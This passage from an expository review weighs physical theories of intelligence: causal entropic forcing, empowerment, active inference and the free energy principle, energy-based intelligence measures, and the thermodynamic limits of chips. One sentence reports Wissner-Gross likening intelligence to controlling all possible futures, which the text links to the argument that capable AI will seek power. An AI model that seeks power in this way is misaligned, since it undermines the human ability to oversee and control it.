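No known force in nature works this way. A gas molecule responds to the forces acting on it now, and it doesn't settle in the middle of its container. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) points out that the researchers imposed the causal entropic force on their particles. A program can calculate such a force because it can work through possible futures before it moves anything. The foresight therefore comes from the program and its accurate model of the box, not from thermodynamics.

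Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent could estimate the force by sampling possible futures from a learned model, and that this might help it survive. This is a reasonable hypothesis about planning, but it makes the "force" a decision rule that a brain or computer carries out using ordinary energy. Evidence for the hypothesis would have to come from studies of how animals choose.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the theory in the *New Yorker* in 2013, partly because they considered its physics made up. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, replied that physicists often explore what would happen under invented laws. He quoted Davis's answer that physicists may like a simple equation that produces something resembling intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power. But Ball came to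 share their doubts about a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's software, Entropica, which made large claims without showing how the software worked.

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the theory without adding a new force. An observer who knows nothing about which path an animal will take can treat all available future paths as equally likely. The most likely immediate choice is then the one that leads to the most paths. In this interpretation, the entropy describes the observer's ignorance rather than something that pushes the animal.

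Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, raises the more damaging objection that the published formula gives no force in the published examples. Suppose that at each small time step the system moves by an amount that its present state determines, plus a random kick. The entropy of a path is then the sum of the entropies of the kicks. If the kicks have the same spread everywhere, as they do in Wissner-Gross and Freer's examples, this sum is the same from every starting state, so it has no slope and the force is zero.

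Elastic walls don't change the result, because they reflect a path without making it more predictable. Absorbing walls could change it, but the behaviour would then come entirely from the walls. As the steps become infinitely short, the entropy diverges and has to be measured relative to some reference motion, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify. Kappen acknowledges that his argument may fail when part of the system is unobserved. That exception might cover the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle or the pole. If he is right, the program that balanced the pole must have calculated something other than the entropy in the formula.

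Even a well-defined drive to keep options open would be a poor general account of intelligence, because agents often need to close options. Marcus and Davis gave the example of marriage, which restricts a person's choices but isn't therefore unintelligent. A chess player who delivers checkmate ends the game, leaving no further moves. Keeping options open makes most sense when an agent doesn't yet know what it will need.

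Wissner-Gross nevertheless presented the work as a guide to AI. He told Inside Science (*Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, 2013) that it was "a grand unified theory of intelligence" and that his software needed no explicit goal. But keeping as many futures open as possible is itself a goal, and the programmers supplied it, along with the horizon and the choice of which disk to push. In io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, he suggested that intelligence may emerge from the effort to control all possible futures, an idea close to the argument that capable AI will seek power. He also cited Go programs, which he said choose the move that preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins. This example counts against his claim that no explicit goal is needed, since a program can't count wins until someone has defined winning.

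### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), had already proposed a measure of options that needs no new force. They define an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity from its actions to its later sensations. In communication theory, channel capacity is the most information that a line can carry. Here the actions are the messages, and what the agent senses afterwards is what arrives. For a sequence of n actions A and a later observation O, empowerment is

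max I(A; O),

where I is mutual information and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. If the world is predictable and the agent senses its exact position, this is just the logarithm of the number of different places it can reach.

For example, suppose an agent on a 5 × 5 grid can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. From the centre, it can end up in any of five cells after one move, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. From a corner, it can end up in only three, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. With two moves, it has 13 possible cells from the centre (3.70 bits) and six from a corner (2.58 bits). An agent that seeks empowerment on this grid therefore heads for the middle, like the particle in the box.

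The two theories give different results when the future is varied but the agent can't control it. Suppose one room moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell whatever it tries to do. Many paths lead out of that room, but the agent's actions don't affect which one it takes, so its one-step empowerment there is zero. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) shows that one generalised form of empowerment amounts to causal entropic forcing with the uncontrollable variation discarded.

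In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) tested a newer rule, the maximum occupancy principle, in such a noisy room. Their agent maximises the entropy of its future actions and, optionally, of the states that follow. When the rule gave weight to the entropy of states, the noisy room could attract or repel the agent, depending on how much the agent discounted the future. The agent also avoided starving, even with no reward for eating, because a dead agent can take no more actions.

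Empowerment is clearly defined, but it measures an agent's situation more than its intelligence. Because the formula takes the maximum over all ways of acting, a clever agent and a foolish one with the same body, sensors and position have the same empowerment. This also limits how informative empowerment per joule is, which *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes as a measure of efficient control.

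### Variational free energy and surprise

In Friston's theory, the surprise of an observation ω is −ln p(ω), where p(ω) is the probability that the agent's model gives to ω. Calculating it directly means adding up every hidden cause that could have produced the observation, which is impractical in a complicated world. Variational free energy gets round this by starting from a guess. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, write it in a form equivalent to

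F(Q) = D[Q(h) ‖ p(h)] − E_Q[ln p(ω | h)].

Q(h) is the agent's belief about a hidden cause h after the observation, and p(h) is its belief beforehand. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. The first term therefore penalizes the agent for changing its belief. The second term, an average over Q, is small when the belief explains the observation well.

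Bayes' rule says that p(h) p(ω | h) = p(h | ω) p(ω). Substituting this into the formula gives

F(Q) = D[Q(h) ‖ p(h | ω)] − ln p(ω).

Since D can't be negative, F is never lower than the surprise. The two are equal when Q is the correct Bayesian belief, p(h | ω).

Suppose an animal thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a bush has fruit. If there is fruit, the animal will smell it with probability 0.9. If there is none, it will still think it smells fruit with probability 0.2. The probability of smelling nothing is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24, so if the animal smells nothing, the surprise is −ln 0.24, or 1.43. If it keeps its estimate at 80 per cent, the free energy F is 1.89. If it lowers its estimate to one in three, as Bayes' rule requires, F falls to its minimum of 1.43.

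Variational free energy is an information-theoretic quantity, distinct from thermodynamic free energy. Its formula can be rearranged into an average "energy" minus an entropy, which resembles U − TS and explains the name. But the "energy" is the negative logarithm of a probability, and the result is in nats, a unit of information, instead of joules. If a brain, a laptop or a person with a pencil revised the estimate about the bush, variational free energy would fall by 0.46 nats in each case, although the three would use very different amounts of physical energy. A system that lowers its variational free energy need not be using energy efficiently, and the second law of thermodynamics doesn't require it to lower this quantity.

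### Acting to avoid surprise

Changing beliefs can lower F only to the level of the surprise. To reduce the surprise itself, the agent has to change what it senses, which is the idea behind active inference. The theory treats preferences as expectations. For example, a person whose model gives a high probability to being warm will find the cold surprising and put on a coat.

An active inference agent plans by choosing actions with low expected free energy, which has two main parts. "Risk" is the gap between the states the agent predicts and those it prefers. "Ambiguity" is how little its future observations would tell it about hidden causes. The ambiguity term explains why such an agent sometimes seeks information when it could stay somewhere safe.

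An old objection is that an agent that avoids surprise should sit in a dark, silent room. Friston and his colleagues answer that animals expect food and company, so the room would soon become surprising. That is a good answer, but it explains the animal's behavior mostly by its built-in expectations. The same mathematics would describe an animal that expected darkness and silence and stayed in the room until it starved.

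Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared active inference with empowerment and maximum occupancy in a simulated 5 × 5 grid, where an agent lost one unit of energy at each step and died at zero. Food came and went at two opposite corners, and the agent had to visit a corner to check for food. The active inference agent preferred all states equally except death. At its more deterministic settings, it survived for a long time by settling near one corner, where it could both eat and get reliable observations. The empowerment agent also stayed local, though it looked only five steps ahead and the other corner was eight moves away. The maximum occupancy agent kept travelling between the two corners.

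Increasing the randomness setting made the active inference agent range further but reduced its survival. When the two agents had similar lifespans and similarly variable actions, the maximum occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the corners per thousand steps and the active inference agent made 3.8. The comparison may favour maximum occupancy, because Moreno-Bote helped to devise it and a grid with only two uncertain places gives an information-seeking agent little reason to travel. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say that an active inference agent would probably explore more in a richer world. Still, the comparison shows that avoiding surprise and keeping options open can lead to different behaviour in the same surroundings. Anyone who defines intelligence as one or the other has to explain why the agent that travels less is more intelligent than the one that travels more, or the reverse.

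### Does everything that lasts make inferences?

The free energy principle is a much broader claim than active inference. Friston argues that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings will behave as if it were minimising variational free energy. The boundary is a "Markov blanket", a set of states that makes the inside and outside statistically independent once the blanket's state is known. A cell's membrane is the usual example. If the cell persists, it keeps returning to a limited range of states, which are by definition unsurprising for it. Each state of the blanket corresponds to an average state inside and a range of probable states outside. Friston treats the average inside state as encoding a belief about the outside, and argues that changes in that state look like Bayesian inference.

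Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that different papers define the Markov blanket in ways that aren't equivalent. They also gave counterexamples to the central result in its original form and showed that a key step, rewriting the system's equations of motion, needs assumptions that Friston had not stated. Friston and two colleagues replied that the critique concerned an early formulation, and they used the critique to discuss what kinds of coupling the argument needs between the inside, the outside and the blanket. Biehl and his colleagues accept that the general idea may still be worth pursuing.

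In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined some of the simplest systems to which the principle should apply, linear ones with random noise and weak coupling. The conditions the principle requires held only in a narrow range of cases, in which the system and its surroundings influenced each other with a symmetry that is unusual in living things. They also objected that the argument confuses the movement of an average state with the average of the movements. The two generally differ because a system's past affects where it goes next. These problems in simple linear systems make it doubtful that the principle is already a law for brains.

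Critics also complain that no observation could refute the free energy principle. Friston agrees, and compares it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in mechanics, a mathematical starting point for deriving testable models. This reply is fair, but physicists trust Hamilton's principle because the models they derive from it make precise, accurate predictions. The free energy principle needs the same kind of support. The success of a model of one brain circuit would be evidence for that model, but would not show that everything with a boundary makes inferences.

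Kagan and colleagues (2022) tried to test active inference in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. They connected cultured neurons to the video game Pong. The neurons received unpredictable electrical stimulation when they missed the ball and a predictable signal when they hit it. Rallies became longer within minutes. Active inference predicts this improvement, but it might also happen if the random stimulation disrupted whatever activity had led to a miss.

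### Are passive models missing something?

Friston and his colleagues have used active inference to criticise generative AI. In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and two co-authors argue that animals understand the world because they act on it and have to cope with the results. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) summarises their argument as a claim that passive generative AI lacks the closed loop needed for genuine sense-making. Friston also has a commercial interest in the question, having served as chief scientist of VERSES, which develops AI based on active inference.

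Training a language model to predict the next word resembles active inference because it lowers the model's average surprise at the text. During this training the model changes only its predictions, whereas an active inference agent can also act to change what it observes.

Experiments on passive training give mixed results. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the predicted moves changed to match. Passive prediction can therefore produce a usable model of a simple world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to predict forces, the forces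 it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. Good predictions don't guarantee that a network has learned the underlying cause, which is roughly what Pezzulo and his colleagues would expect.

But leading AI systems are no longer purely passive. A language model can now write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, and developers use reinforcement learning to train models on the outcomes of such attempts. That is a closed loop, though it runs through a computer terminal rather than a body. Pezzulo and his colleagues could still object that nothing the model does keeps it alive. If they mean that competent behaviour requires a body to look after, the success of these systems at programming and mathematics is strong evidence against that claim. They may instead mean a deeper kind of understanding that needn't show in performance, but then they need another way to test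 for it.

Heins and colleagues (2025), a team at VERSES that included Friston, built an active inference system called AXIOM that learned simple video games within 10,000 steps and generally did better than established reinforcement learning methods. The team designed the games for the purpose, and each involved only a few moving objects. Scale is a problem even in smaller worlds. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's 5 × 5 grid, with 31 energy levels and 121 combinations of beliefs about the food, has about 94,000 states to evaluate.

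## Measuring intelligence in bits per joule

Empowerment and variational free energy don't depend on how much energy an agent uses. Several recent papers account for energy use by measuring intelligence as a ratio, such as bits learned per joule. Some present the ratio as a physical definition of intelligence, which is an identity claim, while others use it only to compare machines fairly. Two results from statistical physics, both published in *Physical Review Letters*, support some of these proposals. One concerns the energy used in remembering, and the other concerns the energy used in learning.

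### The cost of useless memory

Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, considered a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T while a varying outside signal drives it. At each step the signal changes from x_t to x_{t+1}, which does work on the system, and the system then relaxes into a new state. Since the signal influences the state s_t, the state carries some information about it. The system's memory, I_mem, is the mutual information between s_t and the current signal x_t. Its predictive power, I_pred, is the mutual information between s_t and the next signal, x_{t+1}. On average,

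W_diss / k_B T = I_mem − I_pred,

where W_diss is the work irretrievably lost when the signal changes, and the information is in nats. In words, whatever the system remembers that doesn't help it predict the next signal costs it energy. Still and colleagues call this useless part "nostalgia". Over many steps the total nostalgia is a lower bound on the total dissipation, because the system also dissipates energy as it relaxes.

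For example, suppose the signal is 0 or 1 and stays the same from one step to the next nine times out of ten. If the system's state nearly always matches the signal, its memory is about 0.69 nats and its predictive power about 0.37 nats, so it loses about 0.33 k_B T at each step. If the signal is a series of coin flips, the same memory has no predictive power and the loss rises to 0.69 k_B T, the same as for erasing one bit at the Landauer limit.

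The result favours prediction only in systems that have to remember something anyway, as Still and colleagues make clear. A stone that doesn't respond to the signal has no memory and therefore no nostalgia. They also assume that the system can't influence the signal, which excludes any agent that acts on its surroundings. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) analyses agents that do act. In some environments, predicting the next observation requires remembering one's own past actions, but an agent that extracts work as efficiently as possible must forget some of them, so the most efficient agent is not the best predictor.

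### The cost of learning

Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, modelled a neuron that has to learn whether to fire in response to each of a fixed set of input patterns. The correct answers are random. Heat makes the neuron's connection strengths, or weights, fluctuate, while a "learning force" pushes them towards values that give the right answers. The information learned, I, is the mutual information between the correct answers and the neuron's own, added up over the patterns. Goldt and Seifert proved that

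I ≤ ΔS / k_B + Q / k_B T,

where ΔS is the change in the entropy of the weights and Q is the heat they release, both added up over all the weights. The right side is the total entropy production, so a learner can't acquire more information than the entropy it produces. Dividing the left side by the right gives a learning efficiency between 0 and 1.

Learning slowly releases less heat. For a neuron with one weight, a sudden push of strength ν releases 0.5ν² k_B T. Spreading the push over ten times the weight's natural relaxation time reduces this to about 0.09ν² k_B T. A stronger push stores the answer more reliably but releases more heat. With many weights and patterns, the biological rule "fire together, wire together" never reached full efficiency, even with infinitely slow pushes.

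When the answers in its training data are random, a neuron can only memorise them. In *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (2017), Goldt and Seifert had a "teacher" produce the answers by a fixed rule, so that a network could apply what it learned to new inputs. They found that entropy production also limits this kind of learning. The bound is only an upper limit, so a system can produce a lot of entropy and learn nothing.

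### Learned structure and control per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi combine these ideas in two measures, one for learning and one for control. For learning, let Z stand for the hidden facts about an environment, such as the layout of a maze, and let W_pre and W_post be the learner's internal state before and after it explores. The measure is

I(W_post; Z | W_pre) / E,

where E is the energy used inside a stated boundary. Conditioning on W_pre means that the learner gets no credit for what it already knew. Takahashi and Hayashi call the learned structure "epiplexity".

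They derive a ceiling on this ratio in three steps. The learner finds out about Z only through its data, so it can't gain more information about Z than about the data. A version of Goldt and Seifert's inequality then limits the information it gains about the data. Finally, a learner that keeps reusing a finite memory has no net change in its own entropy on average, so ΔS drops out. The learner must therefore release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat per bit, so it can gain at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature, which is also the number of bits one joule could erase at the Landauer limit.

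The ceiling also assumes that the temperature stays constant, that the learner and its data never change state at exactly the same moment, and that the energy used equals the heat released, with none stored in a battery or exported as useful work. Takahashi and Hayashi regard the ceiling as a reference point far above what current hardware achieves.

Takahashi and Hayashi measure control by dividing an agent's empowerment by the average energy its actions use. They expect this measure to have a ceiling of about the same size but don't prove it. The result depends heavily on which energy is counted. For example, a robot that can choose among five places to go each second has 2.32 bits of empowerment. If it draws 100 watts when idle and another 10 watts on average when it moves, counting all the energy gives about 0.02 bits per joule, while counting only the extra energy gives 0.23. They recommend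 using the total by default and listing the idle energy separately.

### Blank memory from outside

Takahashi and Hayashi use a copying example to show how much the choice of boundary matters. Suppose Z is a string of n random bits, and the learner has a register of n zeros that someone else prepared. For each bit of Z that is 1, the learner flips the matching bit of the register. The register is then a copy of Z, so the learner has gained n bits. Like copying onto Bennett's blank tape, this is reversible, so a slow enough machine could do it while releasing as little heat as one likes, and the number of bits learned per joule has no upper limit.

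This doesn't break the learning inequality. The register's entropy rises from zero to n bits, so ΔS accounts for the whole gain even when Q is almost zero. The ceiling of 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule holds only when ΔS is zero on average, which it isn't here because the learner uses up blank memory. To learn another string, the learner must either get a new register or erase the old one, which releases at least n k_B T ln 2 of heat. If the system boundary includes preparing the blank register, the ceiling applies again. Copying with almost no heat is also extremely slow, so Takahashi and Hayashi want bits per second reported alongside bits per joule.

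Something similar happens in real AI systems when developers train a small language model on the output of a large one, as they often do. The small model needs little energy to learn, but only because energy already went into training the large model. Whether to count that energy depends on the purpose of the comparison, not on any physical law.

Takahashi and Hayashi also calculate bits per joule for Pythia, a family of open language models, by comparing the versions with 410 million and 1 billion parameters on a standard test of word prediction. The larger model needs 2.98 bits to encode each token (a word or part of a word) and the smaller one needs 3.44, so the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10⁸ bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule.

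That figure depends on the length of the test text, which is arbitrary. With ten billion tokens, the result for the same two models would be 1 bit per joule. The training energy is also an estimate based on the number of arithmetic operations. And a saving in code length differs from information about Z, so dividing 0.1 by the ceiling of 3.5 × 10²⁰ doesn't give a true efficiency. The method is more useful for comparing models under identical conditions. If the bits needed per token fall with training compute C as a constant plus aC^−α, the saving from each extra joule falls as C^−(α+1). With α at 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute reduces that saving by a factor of about 11. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute such diminishing returns mainly to learning algorithms and engineering losses, since today's hardware is so far from the thermodynamic limit.

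### Test scores per watt

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) starts from performance instead of information. It defines an agent's intelligence, I, as its weighted score on a set of tasks. The measure is the agent's power consumption divided by I, so lower is better. Perrier derives a minimum for this ratio by assuming that I ≤ αN, where N is the number of irreversible bit operations and α is the intelligence gained from each. Perrier justifies this assumption by arguing that planning merges different possible histories and overwrites memory.

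But Bennett's reversible computer could plan without erasing its intermediate steps, so more planning need not mean erasing more bits. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the assumption generalises. Even if it holds, the minimum cannot be calculated until someone measures α.

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured a similar ratio, accuracy divided by power. They wanted to know how often a small model running on a local machine, such as a laptop, could answer the questions that people now send to data centres. They tested more than 20 models, each using at most 20 billion parameters at a time, on eight types of processor. The million or so questions included 500,000 real chatbot prompts, 500,000 reasoning problems and two smaller sets of exam-style questions. For the chatbot prompts, an answer counted as correct if an AI judge rated it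 at least as good as a much larger model's.

For 88.7 per cent of the questions, at least one of the small models succeeded. The best single model averaged 71.4 per cent, so reaching the higher figure would require knowing which model to use for each question. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of questions that the best local model could handle rose from 23.2 to 71.3 per cent. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. Accuracy per joule rose even more, 18-fold, because newer hardware also produces answers faster.

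The gap between 5.3 and 18 comes from a difference in running time. A watt is a joule per second, so a machine that uses the same energy over twice as long draws half the power and scores twice as high per watt. Perrier's ratio has this problem too. Accuracy per joule avoids it, but both ratios can give high scores to very poor performance. On questions with ten possible answers, a chip that guesses at random is right 10 per cent of the time. If it uses a milliwatt, it scores 100 per watt, while a model that is right 80 per cent of the time and uses 100 watts scores 0.008.

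The results here also depend on which energy use is counted. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured power only at the processor running the model, excluding the rest of the machine, cooling and training. Software readings of this kind can be wrong by 10 to 15 per cent. The measurements are adequate for their practical question of how much could be saved by sending each query to a suitable local or cloud model. They estimate savings of 60 to 80 per cent in energy, computation and cost.

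### Work done in the world

The most ambitious identity claim comes from Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, which also applies its framework to quantum measurement and black holes. Fagan defines intelligence as

χ = W_causal / I_irr.

I_irr is the information, in nats, that the agent processes irreversibly. W_causal is the dissipation in the agent's surroundings minus the dissipation that would have occurred if the agent had stayed passive. The subtraction is sensible because it avoids counting events that were already under way, such as a landslide, as the agent's effects.

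A system can have a high χ without any intelligence, because a small trigger can release a lot of energy. Suppose a faulty switch ignites a kilogram of leaked natural gas. If the switch processes one bit (0.69 nats), it causes about 50 million joules of dissipation, so its χ is enormous. Fagan offers a second version that counts only the work aligned with a goal, so it can distinguish an engineer's work from a gas explosion. But Fagan describes such goals as "externally specified", which means the physics doesn't provide them.

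Fagan deals with the boundary problem by choosing whichever boundary gives the agent the highest scores. The boundary therefore depends on the measure and can't serve as an independent check. One of the scores is "consciousness", defined as W_causal divided by the information the agent preserves. Fagan says this isn't meant to describe experience, but the name is still odd, because if two agents do the same work, the one that preserves more information scores lower.

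Two other papers use Landauer's limit to support broad claims about how minds must work. In *Information Physics of Intelligence*, Xu and Li (2025) argue that intelligence evolves to minimise the combined resources used to store and compute results. Their general bound contains a constant measured in joule-seconds. To get Landauer's limit, they replace this constant with k_B T ln 2, which is measured in joules, so the limit doesn't follow from the bound.

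Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, argues that the energy needed to process information forces any finite agent to develop discrete symbols, and therefore language and logic. By Li's formula, a brain running on 20 watts could handle transitions with a complexity of up to about 7 × 10²¹ bits each second, more than the data in four trillion streams of uncompressed high-definition video. That limit is far too high to force a brain to reduce its processing. Li's better argument doesn't need thermodynamics. An agent that treats every observation as unique never sees the same situation twice, so an agent has to group observations to learn from experience.

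Perrier's paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence. The other recent proposals for measuring intelligence are preprints and may not have been peer reviewed.

### Which information is useful?

Djordjevic, who founded a company that makes tools for AI infrastructure, argues that a system can store a great deal of useless information, which none of these ratios takes into account. To show this, Djordjevic compares three simple agents. In each of eight training rounds, an agent sees two random bits. The first determines which action is correct, and the second is irrelevant. The rule learner stores only the first bit, the noise memoriser stores only the second, and the lookup table stores both.

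| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Bits erased in training | Useful bits per bit erased | Average success in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 100% |
| Lookup table | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.042 | 54% |
| Noise memoriser | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0% |

The lookup table stores the most information, but its extra bit is useless. The table matches the rule learner in training and does worse only in new environments, which contain one to four irrelevant bits. The noise memoriser stores and erases as much information as the rule learner but has learned nothing useful. The efficiencies are only illustrative, because they assume that each agent would erase two or three bits per round. The difference between stored and useful information doesn't depend on that assumption.

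If the second bit determines the correct action instead, the noise memoriser becomes the best agent and the rule learner becomes useless. Nothing physical about the agents has changed, including what they store and how much heat they give off. Djordjevic accepts this, writing that the goal is "not something derived from physics alone".

Survival is the obvious candidate for a goal that comes from nature. Djordjevic draws on a proposal by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert that information is meaningful to a system when the system's continued existence depends on it. This works fairly well for a bacterium looking for food, but poorly for a chess program, which continues to exist whether it wins or loses, and for people who knowingly risk their lives for others. Someone has to decide that survival is the right standard, and users of AI systems usually care about a different one.

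### A definition or a measure of efficiency?

These ratios measure efficiency and are poor definitions of intelligence. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that identical models scored at least 1.4 times lower per watt on local processors than on data-centre processors. If the ratio defined intelligence, moving a model to a more efficient chip would make it more intelligent, even though its parameters stayed the same.

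A ratio based on bits learned per joule falls to zero once developers stop training a model, because the model gains no new structure, even while it is solving hard problems. Djordjevic therefore keeps the efficiency of learning separate from capability, which is the average success rate across a chosen range of environments. Takahashi and Hayashi likewise present their measures as a way to report efficiency and don't claim to offer a universal score. Bits per joule can help an engineer choose between two designs if both are tested on the same task, with bits and energy counted in the same way. But an old chip may be the only reason for a low score, and a high score alone doesn't show that a system can do anything difficult.

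## How far computers and brains are from physical limits

Physics limits how fast a machine can compute and how little energy it can use, but these limits are very far apart. Some apply to any possible computer, and others only to chips made of today's transistors. A claim that AI is close to its physical limits, or nowhere near them, may therefore be true for one limit but not another.

### A kilogram of computer

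The most remote ceiling comes from quantum mechanics. Each step of a computation changes the computer's state into a clearly different one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible level, needs at least

Δt = πħ / 2E

to make such a change, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Working in parallel doesn't raise the total, because a designer who splits the energy among a thousand logic gates makes each of them a thousand times slower.

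Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the limits for a one-kilogram, one-litre laptop. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. But the laptop could use all that energy only by turning its matter into a plasma at about 600 million kelvin, a state that Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. With even one error in every ten billion operations, it would take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

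The limit for ordinary matter is lower. If each of the roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei in a kilogram stored one bit, and electromagnetic forces could change each bit 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram could perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* reduces Lloyd's figure for the plasma laptop by a factor of a thousand for parallel work and a billion for serial work, but reduces his figure for ordinary matter only by a factor of ten, to 10³⁹.

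Nvidia's H100 AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Even if each operation counts as 10,000 elementary steps, a kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle perform at least 10²⁰ times as many steps a second. Nobody knows how to build or control such a machine, and Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach these limits. The limits are useful mainly for rebutting the claim that physics forbids computers much faster than ours.

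The speed of light also limits how a computer can be organised. In Lloyd's plasma laptop, a signal would take about ten billion times as long to cross the box as a bit takes to flip, so distant parts would have to work almost independently. Delay already matters in ordinary chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that light in a vacuum travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of the H100, and signals in wires are slower. A smaller machine has shorter delays but less surface through which to lose heat.

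### Why one operation costs so much more than one bit

The H100 draws up to 700 watts. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, it uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 240 million times the Landauer limit for one bit at room temperature. If Nvidia's newer chips have followed the long-run trend that Ho and colleagues cite, in which energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, a chip released four years after the H100 would use about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, still nearly 90 million times the limit.

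These ratios make chips look more wasteful than they are, because one operation involves many bits. The H100's figure is for operations on 16-bit numbers. A machine that multiplied two of these numbers and then discarded both would erase at most 32 bits, and erasing 32 bits takes at least about 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The H100 uses roughly eight million times that.

A real multiplier also produces and overwrites many intermediate results. Ho and colleagues estimate that a multiplier for 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. One for 16-bit numbers needs about 16 times as many, because the work grows with the square of the number of digits, as in long multiplication. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, since it also needs transistors for control, storage and other number formats. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, which is typical,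 an operation takes about 15,000 switching events. Each event, with its share of the wiring, then uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about 16,000 times the Landauer limit.

Reliability accounts for part of that remaining factor. The chance that heat pushes a bit over an energy barrier of height E is roughly exp(−E / k_B T), so an error rate of one in 100 requires a barrier of 4.6 k_B T. A chip with ten billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, performs 10²⁵ switches in about 12 days. Limiting it to one expected error in that time requires a barrier of 58 k_B T, which is 83 times the Landauer limit.

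*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* points out that a machine can in principle recover most of the energy it uses to hold a bit. It then has to lose only k_B T ln 2 when it erases the bit, however reliable the memory is. In the slow Lyon erasures, for example, the measured heat was less than a tenth of the barrier's height. Present chips drain the charge from a transistor quickly and lose nearly all its energy as heat. Circuits that return the charge to the power supply exist, but building whole processors from them would require a substantial redesign.

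Wires often dissipate more energy than transistors. A wire charges and discharges as it carries a changing signal, and each cycle dissipates CV², where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. Wires on chips have a capacitance of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ farads per millimetre, which hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. At 0.7 volts, one cycle in a one-millimetre wire therefore dissipates about 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 34 million times the Landauer limit and about a seventh of the energy the H100 uses for a whole operation.

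Moving data farther takes more energy. Ho and colleagues put the energy needed to fetch a single bit from a separate memory chip at about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules. At that rate, fetching one 16-bit number uses more energy than 100 operations, so programmers try to use each number many times after fetching it.

### The ceiling for today's transistors

Nearly all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor). Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient it could become by adding up the energy lost in transistors and in wires:

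energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V².

Q is the energy lost when a transistor switches, N is the number of switches per operation, c is the capacitance of a wire per metre, and L is the length of wire charged with each switch. The calculation leaves out leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when nothing switches, because it should be small unless the voltage is very low. It uses values drawn at random from a range chosen for each quantity.

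| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Wire length per switch (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation should use about 16 times as much energy, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16 bits, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is a factor of about five, so an improvement of 40-fold to 1,000-fold would be unsurprising. The limit ranges from about what the H100 already achieves, if every quantity takes its worst value, to about 45,000 times that if every quantity takes its best.

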